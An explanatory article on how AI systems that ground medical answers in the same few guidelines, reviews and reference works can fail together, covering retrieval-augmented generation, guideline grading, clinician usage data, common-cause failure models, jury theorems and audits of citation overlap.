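# Correlated failure when AI systems ground answers in a handful of trusted syntheses

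## Grounding AI answers in reviews and guidelines

Many AI systems answer factual questions by searching a chosen set of documents and writing an answer from the results. Developers call this grounding. The answer rests on identified documents instead of only on what the system learned in training. In medicine, those documents are often syntheses, which condense many studies into a conclusion or a recommendation. A systematic review is a synthesis whose authors use a stated method to search for and appraise all the studies on a question. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for care from an expert panel. Edited reference works, such as the subscription services UpToDate and DynaMed, offer doctors short articles on each condition, which staff editors keep current.

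Syntheses contain mistakes, and when several AI systems rely on the same one, a mistake in it can make them all wrong on the same question. The shared document is then a single point of failure. In such correlated failures, systems are wrong together more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance. Doctors who follow the same guideline have always run this risk. AI systems can extend it to more people, and they put more steps between the reader and the original studies. Correlated failure could happen in any field where AI systems rely on a few authoritative texts, but most of the evidence comes from medicine, because medical researchers have counted the errors in their own guidelines and reviews.

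### From trial to answer

Suppose a doctor asks an AI system whether baricitinib, an anti-inflammatory drug first sold for rheumatoid arthritis, helps patients in hospital with severe COVID-19. The evidence for an answer starts with clinical trials. The people who run them make the first judgements when they decide whom to enrol, what to compare the drug with and which outcomes to measure. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023) note in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* that trialists often measure a laboratory value or a scan instead of deaths or strokes, because the trials can then be much shorter and smaller. Anyone who later summarises those trials has only indirect evidence on what patients care about.

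Reviewers then search for every trial of the drug, decide which ones count and how far to trust each, and judge whether the trials are similar enough to pool in a meta-analysis, which combines their results statistically. For baricitinib, the meta-analysis pooled four randomised trials with 10,815 patients. The odds of death were 17% lower with the drug than with standard care. That meant about 110 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 130, a difference of 20 (95% confidence interval 8 to 30).

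A World Health Organization panel then turned this estimate into advice. It rated the evidence on deaths as high-certainty and the evidence on mechanical ventilation as moderate-certainty, because the ventilation estimate was imprecise. It strongly recommended the drug for severe or critical illness. The editors of a reference work use the guideline, the review and any newer trials to write an article on treating COVID-19 in hospital. They decide how much space to give the drug, whether to follow the panel's recommendation, and when new evidence warrants a change.

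After that, software and the engineers who built it do much of the selecting. A retrieval program picks a few passages out of thousands, and a language model, a program that generates text, writes the reply from them. By this point, the results from 10,815 patients have become two or three sentences. The reply may leave out the words "severe or critical" or the certainty rating, depending on which passage the program picked and how the model condensed it. The doctor finally judges whether the advice fits the patient.

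Few people who use a review or guideline repeat the work behind it. Clinicians typically lack the time or skills to appraise the original studies, as Lima and colleagues write, which is why guidelines exist. Early errors and omissions therefore tend to stay. In 2021 the European Society of Cardiology's heart failure panel did not recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs developed for diabetes, for patients with preserved ejection fraction, whose hearts pump out a normal share of their blood but fill poorly. Trials published very shortly after the panel's cut-off date gave high-certainty evidence that the drugs keep such patients out of hospital, but the society had not changed its advice by February 2023. Every AI system confined to that guideline would have left the drugs out of its advice for these patients for well over a year.

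### What a guideline panel does, and how it grades

For each clinical question, a guideline panel specifies the patients, the treatment and the alternative, obtains a systematic review, weighs benefits against harms, and recommends for or against the treatment. Lima and colleagues suggest six checks on the result. Is the recommendation clear? Did the panel consider every alternative a doctor might choose, and every outcome that matters to patients, including harms? Is the recommendation based on an up-to-date systematic review, and does its strength match the certainty of the evidence? Could the panel members' conflicts of interest, financial or otherwise, have influenced it? They say guidelines have improved in recent years but still often fail several of these checks.

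Panels usually attach two grades to a recommendation, one for the evidence and one for the advice. Under GRADE, a scheme endorsed by more than 110 organisations, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies are open to bias, disagree with one another, give imprecise estimates or address the question only indirectly, or if less favourable results appear to have gone unpublished. A strong recommendation means that all or almost all well-informed patients would choose the treatment. A weak one, which some panels call conditional, means that most would but a minority would not, so the doctor needs to discuss the choice with the patient.

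Cardiologists have their own scheme of classes and levels, shown here in its European form.

| | GRADE | European cardiology guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | High, moderate, low or very low certainty | Level A: several randomised trials or meta-analyses. Level B: one randomised trial or large non-randomised studies. Level C: expert consensus or small studies |
| Advice | Strong or weak, for or against | Class I: recommended. Class IIa: should be considered. Class IIb: may be considered. Class III: not recommended |

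The American cardiology societies use much the same classes but divide the levels more finely. In August 2023, the European society finally went from no recommendation on SGLT2 inhibitors to Class I, Level A, the highest class and the highest level.

The strength of a recommendation can differ from the strength of the evidence behind it. A cardiology panel may issue a Class I recommendation at Level C, which is firm advice based on expert opinion. Lima and colleagues treat the GRADE equivalent, a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence, as a red flag outside a few exceptional situations such as life-threatening illness. Readers also cannot always check the grades. A European panel on bedside ultrasound for critically ill newborns and children reported moderate-quality evidence for 28 of its 39 recommendations, yet it cited only seven randomised trials, all of them about placing central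 catheters. An AI answer that includes the grade repeats the panel's judgement of the evidence along with its advice. If the answer omits the grade, readers can mistake a weak recommendation for a settled one.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The usual grounding method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which researchers at Facebook and two universities introduced in 2020. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system, built on 300 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the main guideline body in the United Kingdom.

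The guidelines averaged 9,611 words, too long for a busy doctor to search by eye. The team cut them at their headings into 10,195 passages, splitting the longest and merging the shortest so that each made sense alone. It then converted every passage into two sets of numbers (embeddings). One set records which words occur in the passage and gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is ln((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. Here, a drug name found in ten passages would weigh about 6.9, and a common word found in 5,000 would weigh about 0.7. The other set comes from a neural network that gives passages with similar meanings similar numbers, so that a question about high blood pressure can lead to a passage on hypertension.

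When a user types a question, the program converts it in the same way and calculates how similar it is to each stored passage. It puts the best matches into the language model's prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. In 7,901 test queries, the relevant passage ranked first 81% of the time and in the top ten 99.1% of the time.

None of these steps tests whether a passage is true. The similarity score measures only whether the passage is about the question. Developers can add other criteria, and *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes some used by OpenEvidence, a US company whose AI platform answers clinicians' questions. It labels cited sources as highly relevant (as assessed by its proprietary retrieval algorithm), as coming from a top journal, or as new research from the past year. Prestige and date are reasonable guides to quality, but a mistaken guideline from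 a leading society could score well on all three criteria.

### Why developers ground answers this way

Developers ground answers mainly to reduce invented facts. Lewis and colleagues measured faithfulness, the degree to which the source text supports an answer, on 70 questions. Retrieval raised it by 64.7 percentage points, to 99.5%, for OpenAI's o4-mini model. Part of that gain follows from the definition, since a model without the guideline can give a correct answer that the text does not support. Faithfulness also doesn't measure whether the source text is right. EBSCO (2025), the publisher of DynaMed, puts the rate of invented facts in general-purpose models at 17% to 45%. However, EBSCO sells a product meant to reduce that rate, and the studies behind the range predate today's models.

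Grounding also keeps answers current. A model's training data ends at a fixed date, but an editor can replace an article in the store without retraining the model.

The remaining attraction is that readers can check the citations. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, describes the product as a search engine that always provides sources, according to *OpenEvidence*, a librarians' review by Martyniuk and McNeil (2026). In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 of its references and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not examine whether the references supported the claims. Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross wrote in a *JAMA* editorial of October 2026, summarised by Jeannot (2026) in *OpenEvidence*, that a citation does not guarantee that the system has interpreted the source correctly or that the source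 applies to the patient. Correlated failure is harder still to catch by checking citations, because if the error is in the guideline, a conscientious doctor who follows the link will find the same error in a document issued by an official body.

### Who supplies the documents

OpenEvidence has built its library largely through agreements with publishers. In February 2025 the NEJM Group agreed to provide everything published since 1990 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and four sister publications (OpenEvidence, 2025). OpenEvidence has a similar agreement with *JAMA*. In March 2026 the publisher Wiley agreed to license the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. Cochrane, which produces the reviews, says they are widely used to inform clinical guidelines worldwide. The deal also covers a collection of short clinical answers drawn from those reviews, as well as more than 400 journals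 and books, according to Wiley's release on Business Wire. An OpenEvidence statement reprinted in MedBound Times' *OpenEvidence Milestone* also lists the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which issues cancer guidelines, as a partner. Verified US physicians use the platform for free and see advertisements, many from drug companies, according to the Miami Herald.

The AI versions of UpToDate and DynaMed need no such agreements for their core text because their owners already publish it. Wolters Kluwer (2025) announced UpToDate Expert AI in September 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reports that the tool has no access to the wider web and draws only on UpToDate, which 7,600 expert clinicians and more than 50 in-house physician editors write and review. Dyna AI, which EBSCO launched in early 2024, likewise answers only from DynaMed's articles.

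These are different forms of curation, the practice of restricting a system to documents that someone has chosen and maintains. At UpToDate and DynaMed, editors settle most disagreements between studies before anyone asks a question. OpenEvidence keeps a much larger library and leaves more of the selection to its retrieval program when someone asks a question. However, DynaMed's editors monitor thousands of journals as well as new guidelines, so a mistake in one influential review or guideline could enter both a DynaMed article and OpenEvidence's library. Spichak (2026) reports a dispute over whether such products answer more accurately than general-purpose models.

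### How many clinicians rely on it

On 15 October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in *JAMA* the first large study of how clinicians use such a platform. They followed 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, who sent OpenEvidence about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, according to Azra Bihorac's commentary *When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). *KI im Praxisalltag* (Gesund.at, 2026) reports that the average active user went from 18 questions a month to almost 40.

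The researchers used a language model to sort questions by purpose. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' questions, information about drugs 14.1% and diagnosis 13.9%. If the 38.8 million classified questions behind these shares are typical of the rest, physicians alone asked about treatment some 57 million times. Most guideline recommendations also concern the choice of treatment, so an error in one would bear on the most common kind of question. Jeannot points out that most published evaluations of medical AI test diagnosis and exam questions instead.

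Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the asker's own field. Emergency physicians had the highest share, partly because they treat heart problems, lung problems and broken bones in a single shift. These shares matter because the asker is the last check on an answer. A cardiologist may notice that an answer about heart failure is out of date, but has less knowledge to check an answer about a skin disease.

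The study describes the use of one platform in one country and did not measure whether answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the publisher of *JAMA* licenses content to the company. A broader survey is consistent with the study's findings, though it relies on physicians' own reports. Of 1,692 US physicians who took part in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), nearly 40% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024.

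### The argument in five premises

The case against grounding AI systems in a handful of trusted syntheses runs as follows.

1. Systems share few sources. Those that answer the same kind of question rely on a small number of syntheses, and largely on the same ones.
2. Those sources are sometimes wrong, on questions that affect people's care.
3. Further syntheses do not supply independent checks. Two guidelines that agree may rest on the same trials or come from the same experts.
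4. Models pass the errors on. A model with a wrong passage in its prompt usually repeats the mistake, even where its training contained better information.
5. The alternatives are better. Some other way of choosing sources, or of doing without them, would produce fewer shared errors and would not cost more in other respects, such as people's ability to inspect and correct what the systems use.

AI systems will have correlated failures if they share sources, those sources contain errors, and the models repeat them. The premise about further syntheses rules out the easy remedy of giving every system a second guideline and having it flag disagreements. Even so, developers would have reason to change course only if the alternatives are better, because the risk of correlated failure could be real but smaller than the risks of every alternative.

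## What correlated failure is and how to measure it

Two AI systems A and B have correlated failures on a set of questions if P(A and B wrong) is greater than P(A wrong) × P(B wrong). Suppose each system gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be wrong on about 10 questions. If they are both wrong on 80, something connects the mistakes. Rausand's *Risk Assessment* uses the term "negative dependence" for the opposite case, in which joint failures are rarer than chance would predict. Positive dependence, where failures are correlated as defined here, usually matters more when engineers analyse risk.

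*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a measured example. Two AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) ran on the same model and failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. The correlation between yes-or-no outcomes like these is called phi. It is the joint failure rate minus the rate expected by chance, divided by √[a(1−a)b(1−b)], where a and b are the two agents' failure rates. Phi is 0 when failures are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. For these agents, it is about 0.92.

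### How it differs from other kinds of error

Correlation between failures is separate from the average error rate. Two systems that each miss 30% of questions have uncorrelated failures if they miss them independently, while two that each miss only 1% have perfectly correlated failures if they always miss the same 1%.

Bias is consistent error in one direction, such as overstating how well drugs work. A single system can be biased. Systems with the same bias will tend to fail together, but correlated failure could also happen without bias, for example if several systems relied on a reference article with a misprinted dose.

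*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists hallucination among model failures and changes in retrieved documents among data problems. In testing, a faithfulness check should catch a dose the model invented, because no passage supports it, but it will pass a misprinted dose that the system copied accurately.

A failure can also spread from one system to the next. In a lecture on dependent failures, Zio (2025) distinguishes common-cause failures, which result directly from one shared cause, from cascading failures, in which one component's failure increases the load on the others. The lecture uses the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as its example of a common cause and the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States as its example of a cascade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for public services that depend on AI, and notes that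 correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade.

If ten AI systems repeat an error from the same mistaken guideline, their errors have a common cause, and no system has affected another. In a cascade, one system's error leads to another's, for example when a wrong answer ends up in a review that the next system retrieves. Developers could prevent that by keeping AI-written text out of the library, but the systems would still read the mistaken guideline. The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. In some of the runs in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, one agent handed its work to the other, so a failure could have spread. But failures also coincided when the agents worked in parallel on models from different vendors, where the odds that one agent failed were about 18 times higher if the other had failed.

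### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers protect critical equipment with spares. If a pump fails one time in a thousand, it and a spare that fails independently will both fail one time in a million. If both run off the same power supply, they can fail together far more often, because one outage stops both.

Nuclear engineers began to model this problem in the 1970s. An early example is Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, concluded that such failures cannot be ignored. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling them to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. One common shortcut is the beta factor, roughly the probability that when one component fails, its spare fails from the same cause.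 The field never settled on a definition of common-cause failure, a term that "means different things to different people", according to *On the definition of common-cause failures*.

Correlated failure is harder to avoid in software because copies of a program contain the same bugs, so some engineers had several teams write the same program separately and used the majority output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, showed that versions written independently can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for every team to handle correctly.

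Two coin tosses can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks a condition at random, with equal chances, and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. The extra 0.01 is the variance of the tails probability across the two conditions.

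The same holds for programs. The chance that two versions both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the variance, across inputs, of the share of versions that fail. Even when failure rates are low, failures are independent only if every input is equally likely to cause one, and Eckhardt and Lee thought that unlikely in most applications. In one of their examples, each version failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the variation across inputs that they assumed, reaching that rate took seventeen versions. They had to assume the variation because they had little data on how failures coincide.

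### A model of a shared source

The same reasoning gives a small model of AI systems that share a synthesis. Let s be the source error rate, the share of questions on which the synthesis is wrong. Let t be the pass-on rate, the probability that a system gives a wrong answer when the source is wrong. Let e be the probability that it gives a wrong answer when the source is right, because it misread the passage, retrieved the wrong one or made something up. Suppose that all the systems have the same t and e and that, given whether the source is right or wrong on a question, they err independently of one another.

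Each system's overall error rate is then

p = st + (1−s)e.

Two systems are both wrong with probability st² + (1−s)e². Subtracting p², the probability expected by chance, leaves s(1−s)(t−e)². This is Eckhardt and Lee's variance for the case where the failure probability takes only two values, t and e. Dividing by p(1−p) gives the correlation:

ρ = s(1−s)(t−e)² / [p(1−p)].

The correlation is zero if the source is never wrong. It is also zero if t equals e, since the systems are then no more likely to err when the source is wrong than when it is right.

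With illustrative values of s = 5%, t = 90% and e = 2%, each system is wrong 6.4% of the time, and the correlation between two systems' errors is about 0.61. Real values differ between fields and between models. If one system is wrong, a second is also wrong 64% of the time, ten times the rate for independent systems. That 64% is the closest thing in the model to a beta factor. Three systems are all wrong on 3.6% of questions, compared with 0.03% if their errors were independent. A majority vote among the three is wrong 5.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% under independence.

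The table shows what happens when one value changes at a time.

| Source wrong (s) | Passed on (t) | Other errors (e) | Each system wrong (p) | Correlation (ρ) | All three wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 6.4% | 0.61 | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 2.9% | 0.27 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 2% | 4.4% | 0.26 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 14.0% | 0.25 | 3.7% | 7.5% |

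The last three rows have almost the same correlation but very different risks. Making the source more accurate, or making the systems better at resisting its errors, reduces both the correlation and the number of joint failures. Making the systems careless also reduces the correlation, because they make many unrelated mistakes, but all three systems still fail together as often as before. Eliminating every misreading and invented fact (e = 0) makes the systems more accurate but raises the correlation to about 0.90. A high correlation can therefore come from well-engineered systems relying on an imperfect source, so it is hard to interpret without the error rate and the rate of joint failure.

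Language models may make some of the same mistakes whatever they read, which would make correlated failure worse than the model above predicts. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, study AI agents that vote on whether to approve changes to computer systems. They split the covariance of two agents' failures (the numerator of the correlation) into a part due to a shared cause and a part that remains once the state of that cause is known. The model above sets the remaining part to zero. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

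Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of test questions the rate was 60%, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. They chose this measure because it corrects for accuracy, so two good models do not look correlated just for getting most questions right. Unlike phi, it also distinguishes models that give the same wrong answer from models that give different ones. If two systems recommend different wrong drugs, their disagreement may alert the doctor, but the doctor gets no such warning if both copy the same wrong recommendation.

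### What a vote is worth

The classic argument for asking many sources is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter chooses between two options, is right with the same probability above one half, and votes independently. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Condorcet used the model to argue that decisions improve as more people take part.

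The theorem requires votes to be independent. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* points out that without independence, the majority may be right no more often than a single voter, however many people vote. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a 1989 result in which one very influential source limits a group's accuracy, whatever the group's size. If everyone follows that source, the majority's answer is the same as the source's.

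Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, trace the problem to shared evidence. Condorcet's independence assumption requires that jurors' votes share no influence beyond whether the defendant is guilty. In a courtroom, and in many expert panels, the votes also share a body of evidence. Adding jurors shows more clearly how people interpret that evidence, but cannot reveal that it is misleading. Likewise, adding AI systems that rely on the same guideline cannot reveal that the guideline is misleading.

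In the worked example, most systems are wrong when the source is wrong and right when it is right. As the number of systems grows, the majority's error rate therefore approaches s, or 5%. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that, more generally, when voters share a cause of error, the error rate of a large vote approaches the probability that the cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Three systems already come very close to the 5% limit, with an error rate of 4.97%. Five reach 4.96%, and seven do slightly worse, at 4.99%, because a larger vote is less likely to be right by luck when the source is wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar pattern in one of their examples, where seven versions beat any larger number. Kaniovski (2008) found that under other assumptions, adding jurors can hurt up to a certain jury size and help after that.

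Another way to express the loss is an effective number of systems. Count the share of N systems that are wrong on a question. The variance of that share is p(1−p)/N if they are independent, and 1+(N−1)ρ times as large if each pair has correlation ρ. N correlated systems therefore give an average as precise as one from

N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

independent systems. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, established the general point for sources whose estimates have related errors: together they provide the same information as a smaller number of independent sources. In the worked example, ten systems are worth about 1.5 independent ones. No number of additional systems could bring the total above 1/ρ, or about 1.6.

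Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Differences in item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved. The nine language models had no reference work in common, so the model with s, t and e leaves out this part of the correlation.

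The effective number describes the precision of an average. It doesn't give the chance that everyone is wrong, and calculating it requires error rates that may not have been measured. He and Yu suggest a simpler count, the smallest number of upstream faults that could reach enough voters to decide the outcome. If three out of five reviewers must approve a change and one stale data feed reaches three of them, the count is one. Adding reviewers doesn't raise the count if the threshold stays at three, and neither does running three different models on the same corrupted data. By this count, ten AI products that read the same guideline have a single point of failure, whichever companies made them. The count doesn't measure how likely that failure is.

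### Ten systems with one source, or with ten

Suppose ten AI systems all use the same source, which is wrong on 2% of questions. Now suppose instead that each system has its own source, and each source is wrong on 6% of questions, independently of the others. For simplicity, assume that every question has a yes-or-no answer and that the systems repeat their sources exactly.

| | One shared source | Ten independent sources |
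|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 10,000 | 200 | 600 |
| Questions on which at least one system is wrong | 2% | 46% |
| Questions on which all ten are wrong | 2% | About 6 in 10 trillion |

A doctor who asks one system and acts on the answer should prefer the shared source, because it leads to a third as many mistakes. That doctor's patient is no worse off if other systems gave other doctors the same wrong answer. For most harm from wrong medical advice, twice as many bad prescriptions also harm about twice as many people, so the expected total depends on the average error rate and not on how correlated the errors are. The case against a shared source is therefore weak for ordinary use like this, unless the alternatives are about as accurate.

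The comparison changes when people use the systems to check each other. With one shared source, a second system always agrees with the first, so a doctor who asks both is still wrong 2% of the time and gets no warning. With independent sources, both systems are wrong on only 0.36% of questions, but they disagree on another 11.3%, and the doctor has to work out which is right. If the doctor resolves more than about 85% of those disagreements correctly, the less accurate sources lead to fewer final errors than the shared one. A doctor who is in a hurry or asking about an unfamiliar specialty may not resolve that many.

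According to Aksu, a checker's acceptance of an answer multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the rate at which the checker accepts right answers, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the example with s, t and e, agreement from an independent system with the same error rate would multiply the odds by 14.6, raising the chance of a correct answer from 93.6% to 99.5%. Agreement from a system that shares the source would multiply them by only 1.5, raising the chance to 95.7%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the extreme case for AI safety measures, in which ten layers of protection with perfectly correlated failures protect no better than one.

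Joint failure also matters more when harm grows faster than the number of errors. A hospital can treat a few patients who react badly to a drug, but it may not cope if every department prescribes that drug in the same week. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of systems that are wrong at once. The shared source then causes an average harm of 0.02 × 10² = 2.0 units per question, against 0.92 for the ten independent sources, even though it produces a third as many errors. We would need data to know how often harm from medical errors grows this way, but for most treatment decisions it is probably closer to a simple sum of the errors.

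People often notice errors because two sources disagree. Eckhardt and Lee observed that a failure someone detects is potentially less serious, because control can pass to a higher authority, though they cautiously counted both detected and undetected cases as failures. In the example with s, t and e, when at least one of three systems is wrong, all three are wrong 34% of the time, and comparing their answers then reveals nothing. With independent errors at the same rate, that share would be about 0.1%. But ten independent sources would produce a disagreement on 46% of questions, and few doctors could look into them all. A shared source leads to far fewer disagreements, but its own errors rarely cause one. Those errors last until a new trial, an editor or an attentive specialist exposes them, so the harm depends on how quickly someone corrects the source as well as on how often it is wrong.

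## How far AI systems share sources and mistakes

An AI system can rely heavily on a source that no other system uses. In March 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search systems, which look up web pages and write answers with citations (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). Wenxin, the Chinese search company Baidu's chatbot, took 20% of its citations from Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu also owns. The other nine systems never cited Baijiahao. All ten cited the Chinese shopping site SMZDM, but it supplied fewer than 2% of the citations overall.

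Wenxin's dependence on Baijiahao is an example of concentration within one system, while the shared use of SMZDM is an example of overlap between systems. Concentration determines how many of a system's answers one bad source can affect. A bad source can make different systems fail together only if their sources overlap, so the premise that AI systems share a few syntheses depends on overlap. Most available figures measure concentration because researchers can calculate it from a single system's citations.

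### Medical products

Lotan and colleagues examined 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 standardised prompts in five specialties, about 33 per prompt. Most were recent and came from high-impact journals. A few journals dominated the references more in some specialties than in others.

The study's count of 33 references per answer doesn't show how much each one contributed, or whether it supported the answer at all. Although 33 is more than a handful, a single guideline could determine the recommendation while the other 32 articles supply background. The study also covered only one product, so it cannot measure overlap between products.

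Editors of reference works cite a small part of the literature. *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* (Abdalla, Abdalla and Abdalla, 2023) sampled more than 10,000 UpToDate articles every three months from 2011 to 2020. In that time UpToDate's editors added 37,050 references from 887 journals and left out about 2.4 million other studies from the same 18 specialties. The share of the literature they cited ranged from 0.4% in pathology to 2.4% in neurology.

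Most medical papers are of no direct use to a doctor choosing a treatment, so the editors could cite a low share of them without missing anything important. But in half the specialties they cited fewer than one in ten phase III trials, the large trials that usually come last before a drug's approval. In internal medicine they cited 299 of 822 phase III trials, or 36%.

The editors were more likely to cite practice guidelines than any other type of article, and in half the specialties they cited more than 13% of the guidelines published. In 12 of the 18 specialties, they also cited a larger share of the articles in journals with higher impact factors. The correlation ranged from 0.29 in oncology to 0.86 in rheumatology.

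If the editors of DynaMed and the retrieval program at OpenEvidence favour the same journals and guidelines, the three products will share many sources. Shared sources are likely for treatment recommendations, because only a few societies issue guidelines on any one disease and a careful editor would consult all of them. They are less likely for rare conditions. In dermatology, about a third of the new UpToDate references were case reports, which describe individual patients, and two editors could easily pick different ones. Neither study compared two products on the same questions, so the amount of overlap is unknown.

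Overlap would also matter less if nearly everyone used the same product, because a mistake in that product's sources could reach most clinicians even if no other system shared it. *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared internet searches for OpenEvidence and for the AI versions of DynaMed and ClinicalKey, another reference service, up to June 2025. OpenEvidence accounted for 98.7% of these searches. Searches are a poor measure of use, though, because hospital staff often open a subscription service from a link in their own software. The period also ended before UpToDate launched its AI version.

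### Concentration in general AI search

General-purpose systems search the open web, and researchers have audited them more thoroughly. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four systems 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They counted citations by web domain, so all Wikipedia pages together count as one source.

| System | Share of citations from its 25 most-cited domains |
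|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31.6% |
| ChatGPT | 29.9% |
| Gemini | 27.9% |
| Copilot | 15.6% |

The rest of the citations were widely scattered. Across the four systems, 59% of the domains appeared only once. Wikipedia came first with 3.6% of all citations, followed by PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers, with 3.3%.

Liu and colleagues found a wider range among their ten systems, half a dozen of them Chinese. The 20 most-cited domains supplied 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of Wenxin's. Concentration also depended on the type of question, and for the typical system the top 20 domains supplied 31% of the citations on news and 47% on products. The questions concerned products, software, news and opinions, so the figures may not apply to medicine.

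Some of the concentration comes from systems citing their owners' sites. Baidu's Wenxin took 24.4% of its citations from Baidu's sites, nearly 14 times those sites' share on the other systems. ByteDance's Doubao took 25.9% from ByteDance's sites. This makes each system's sources more concentrated but reduces the overlap between systems. UpToDate Expert AI and Dyna AI are the extreme case, since each answers only from its owner's articles. Two such products have no documents in common, so they can share a mistake only if both sets of editors adopted it.

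### Overlap between systems

The usual measure of overlap between two lists is the Jaccard index, the number of items that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one. It runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Google's AI search and Grok, xAI's chatbot, shared eight of their ten most-cited domains. Together their lists contained 12 different domains, so the index was 8/12, or 0.67.

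That was the highest value Liu and colleagues found for top-ten lists. For top-20 lists, the average across all pairs of systems was 0.20, which means two systems shared about seven domains out of 20. For top-50 lists it was 0.16, or about 14 out of 50. Pairs of one Chinese and one English-language system shared even fewer. Even so, the systems did not choose independently. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from the 6,356 domains in the audit would rarely share even one.

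The four systems cited many of the same websites but, according to a rough check using Allaham and Diakopoulos's counts, rarely the same pages. On health questions, the systems' lists of cited pages add up to 8,909 entries and contain 8,640 different pages, so by this count at most 269 pages, about 3%, were on more than one list. The true share may be somewhat higher, because one page can have several web addresses.

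Comparing the web addresses that AI systems cite can miss shared sources, because two different pages can rest on the same synthesis. For example, a hospital's leaflet on heart failure and a Wikipedia article on it may both restate one society's guideline. If the guideline is wrong, a system that cites the leaflet and a system that cites Wikipedia will both be wrong, even though the addresses they cite don't overlap. Domain counts can also exaggerate sharing, since two systems that both cite PubMed Central may have retrieved entirely different papers.

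There is good evidence that AI search draws on many pages that most people would not find for themselves. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. One of the five was AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its results. On average, 53% of the domains behind a summary were outside the top ten ordinary results, and 27% were outside the top 100. The summaries' sources also changed faster than the ordinary results. When the researchers repeated the queries about two months later, the overlap with the earlier pages, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.18 for the summaries and 0.45 for ordinary results.

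These wider searches did not cover more topics than ordinary search results. The five AI systems covered 71% to 78% of the topics the researchers identified for each query, and the ordinary results covered 78%. The first five ordinary results usually covered most of them. Many of the additional pages presumably repeated what was in the top results, in which case counting pages overstates how many independent sources a system has.

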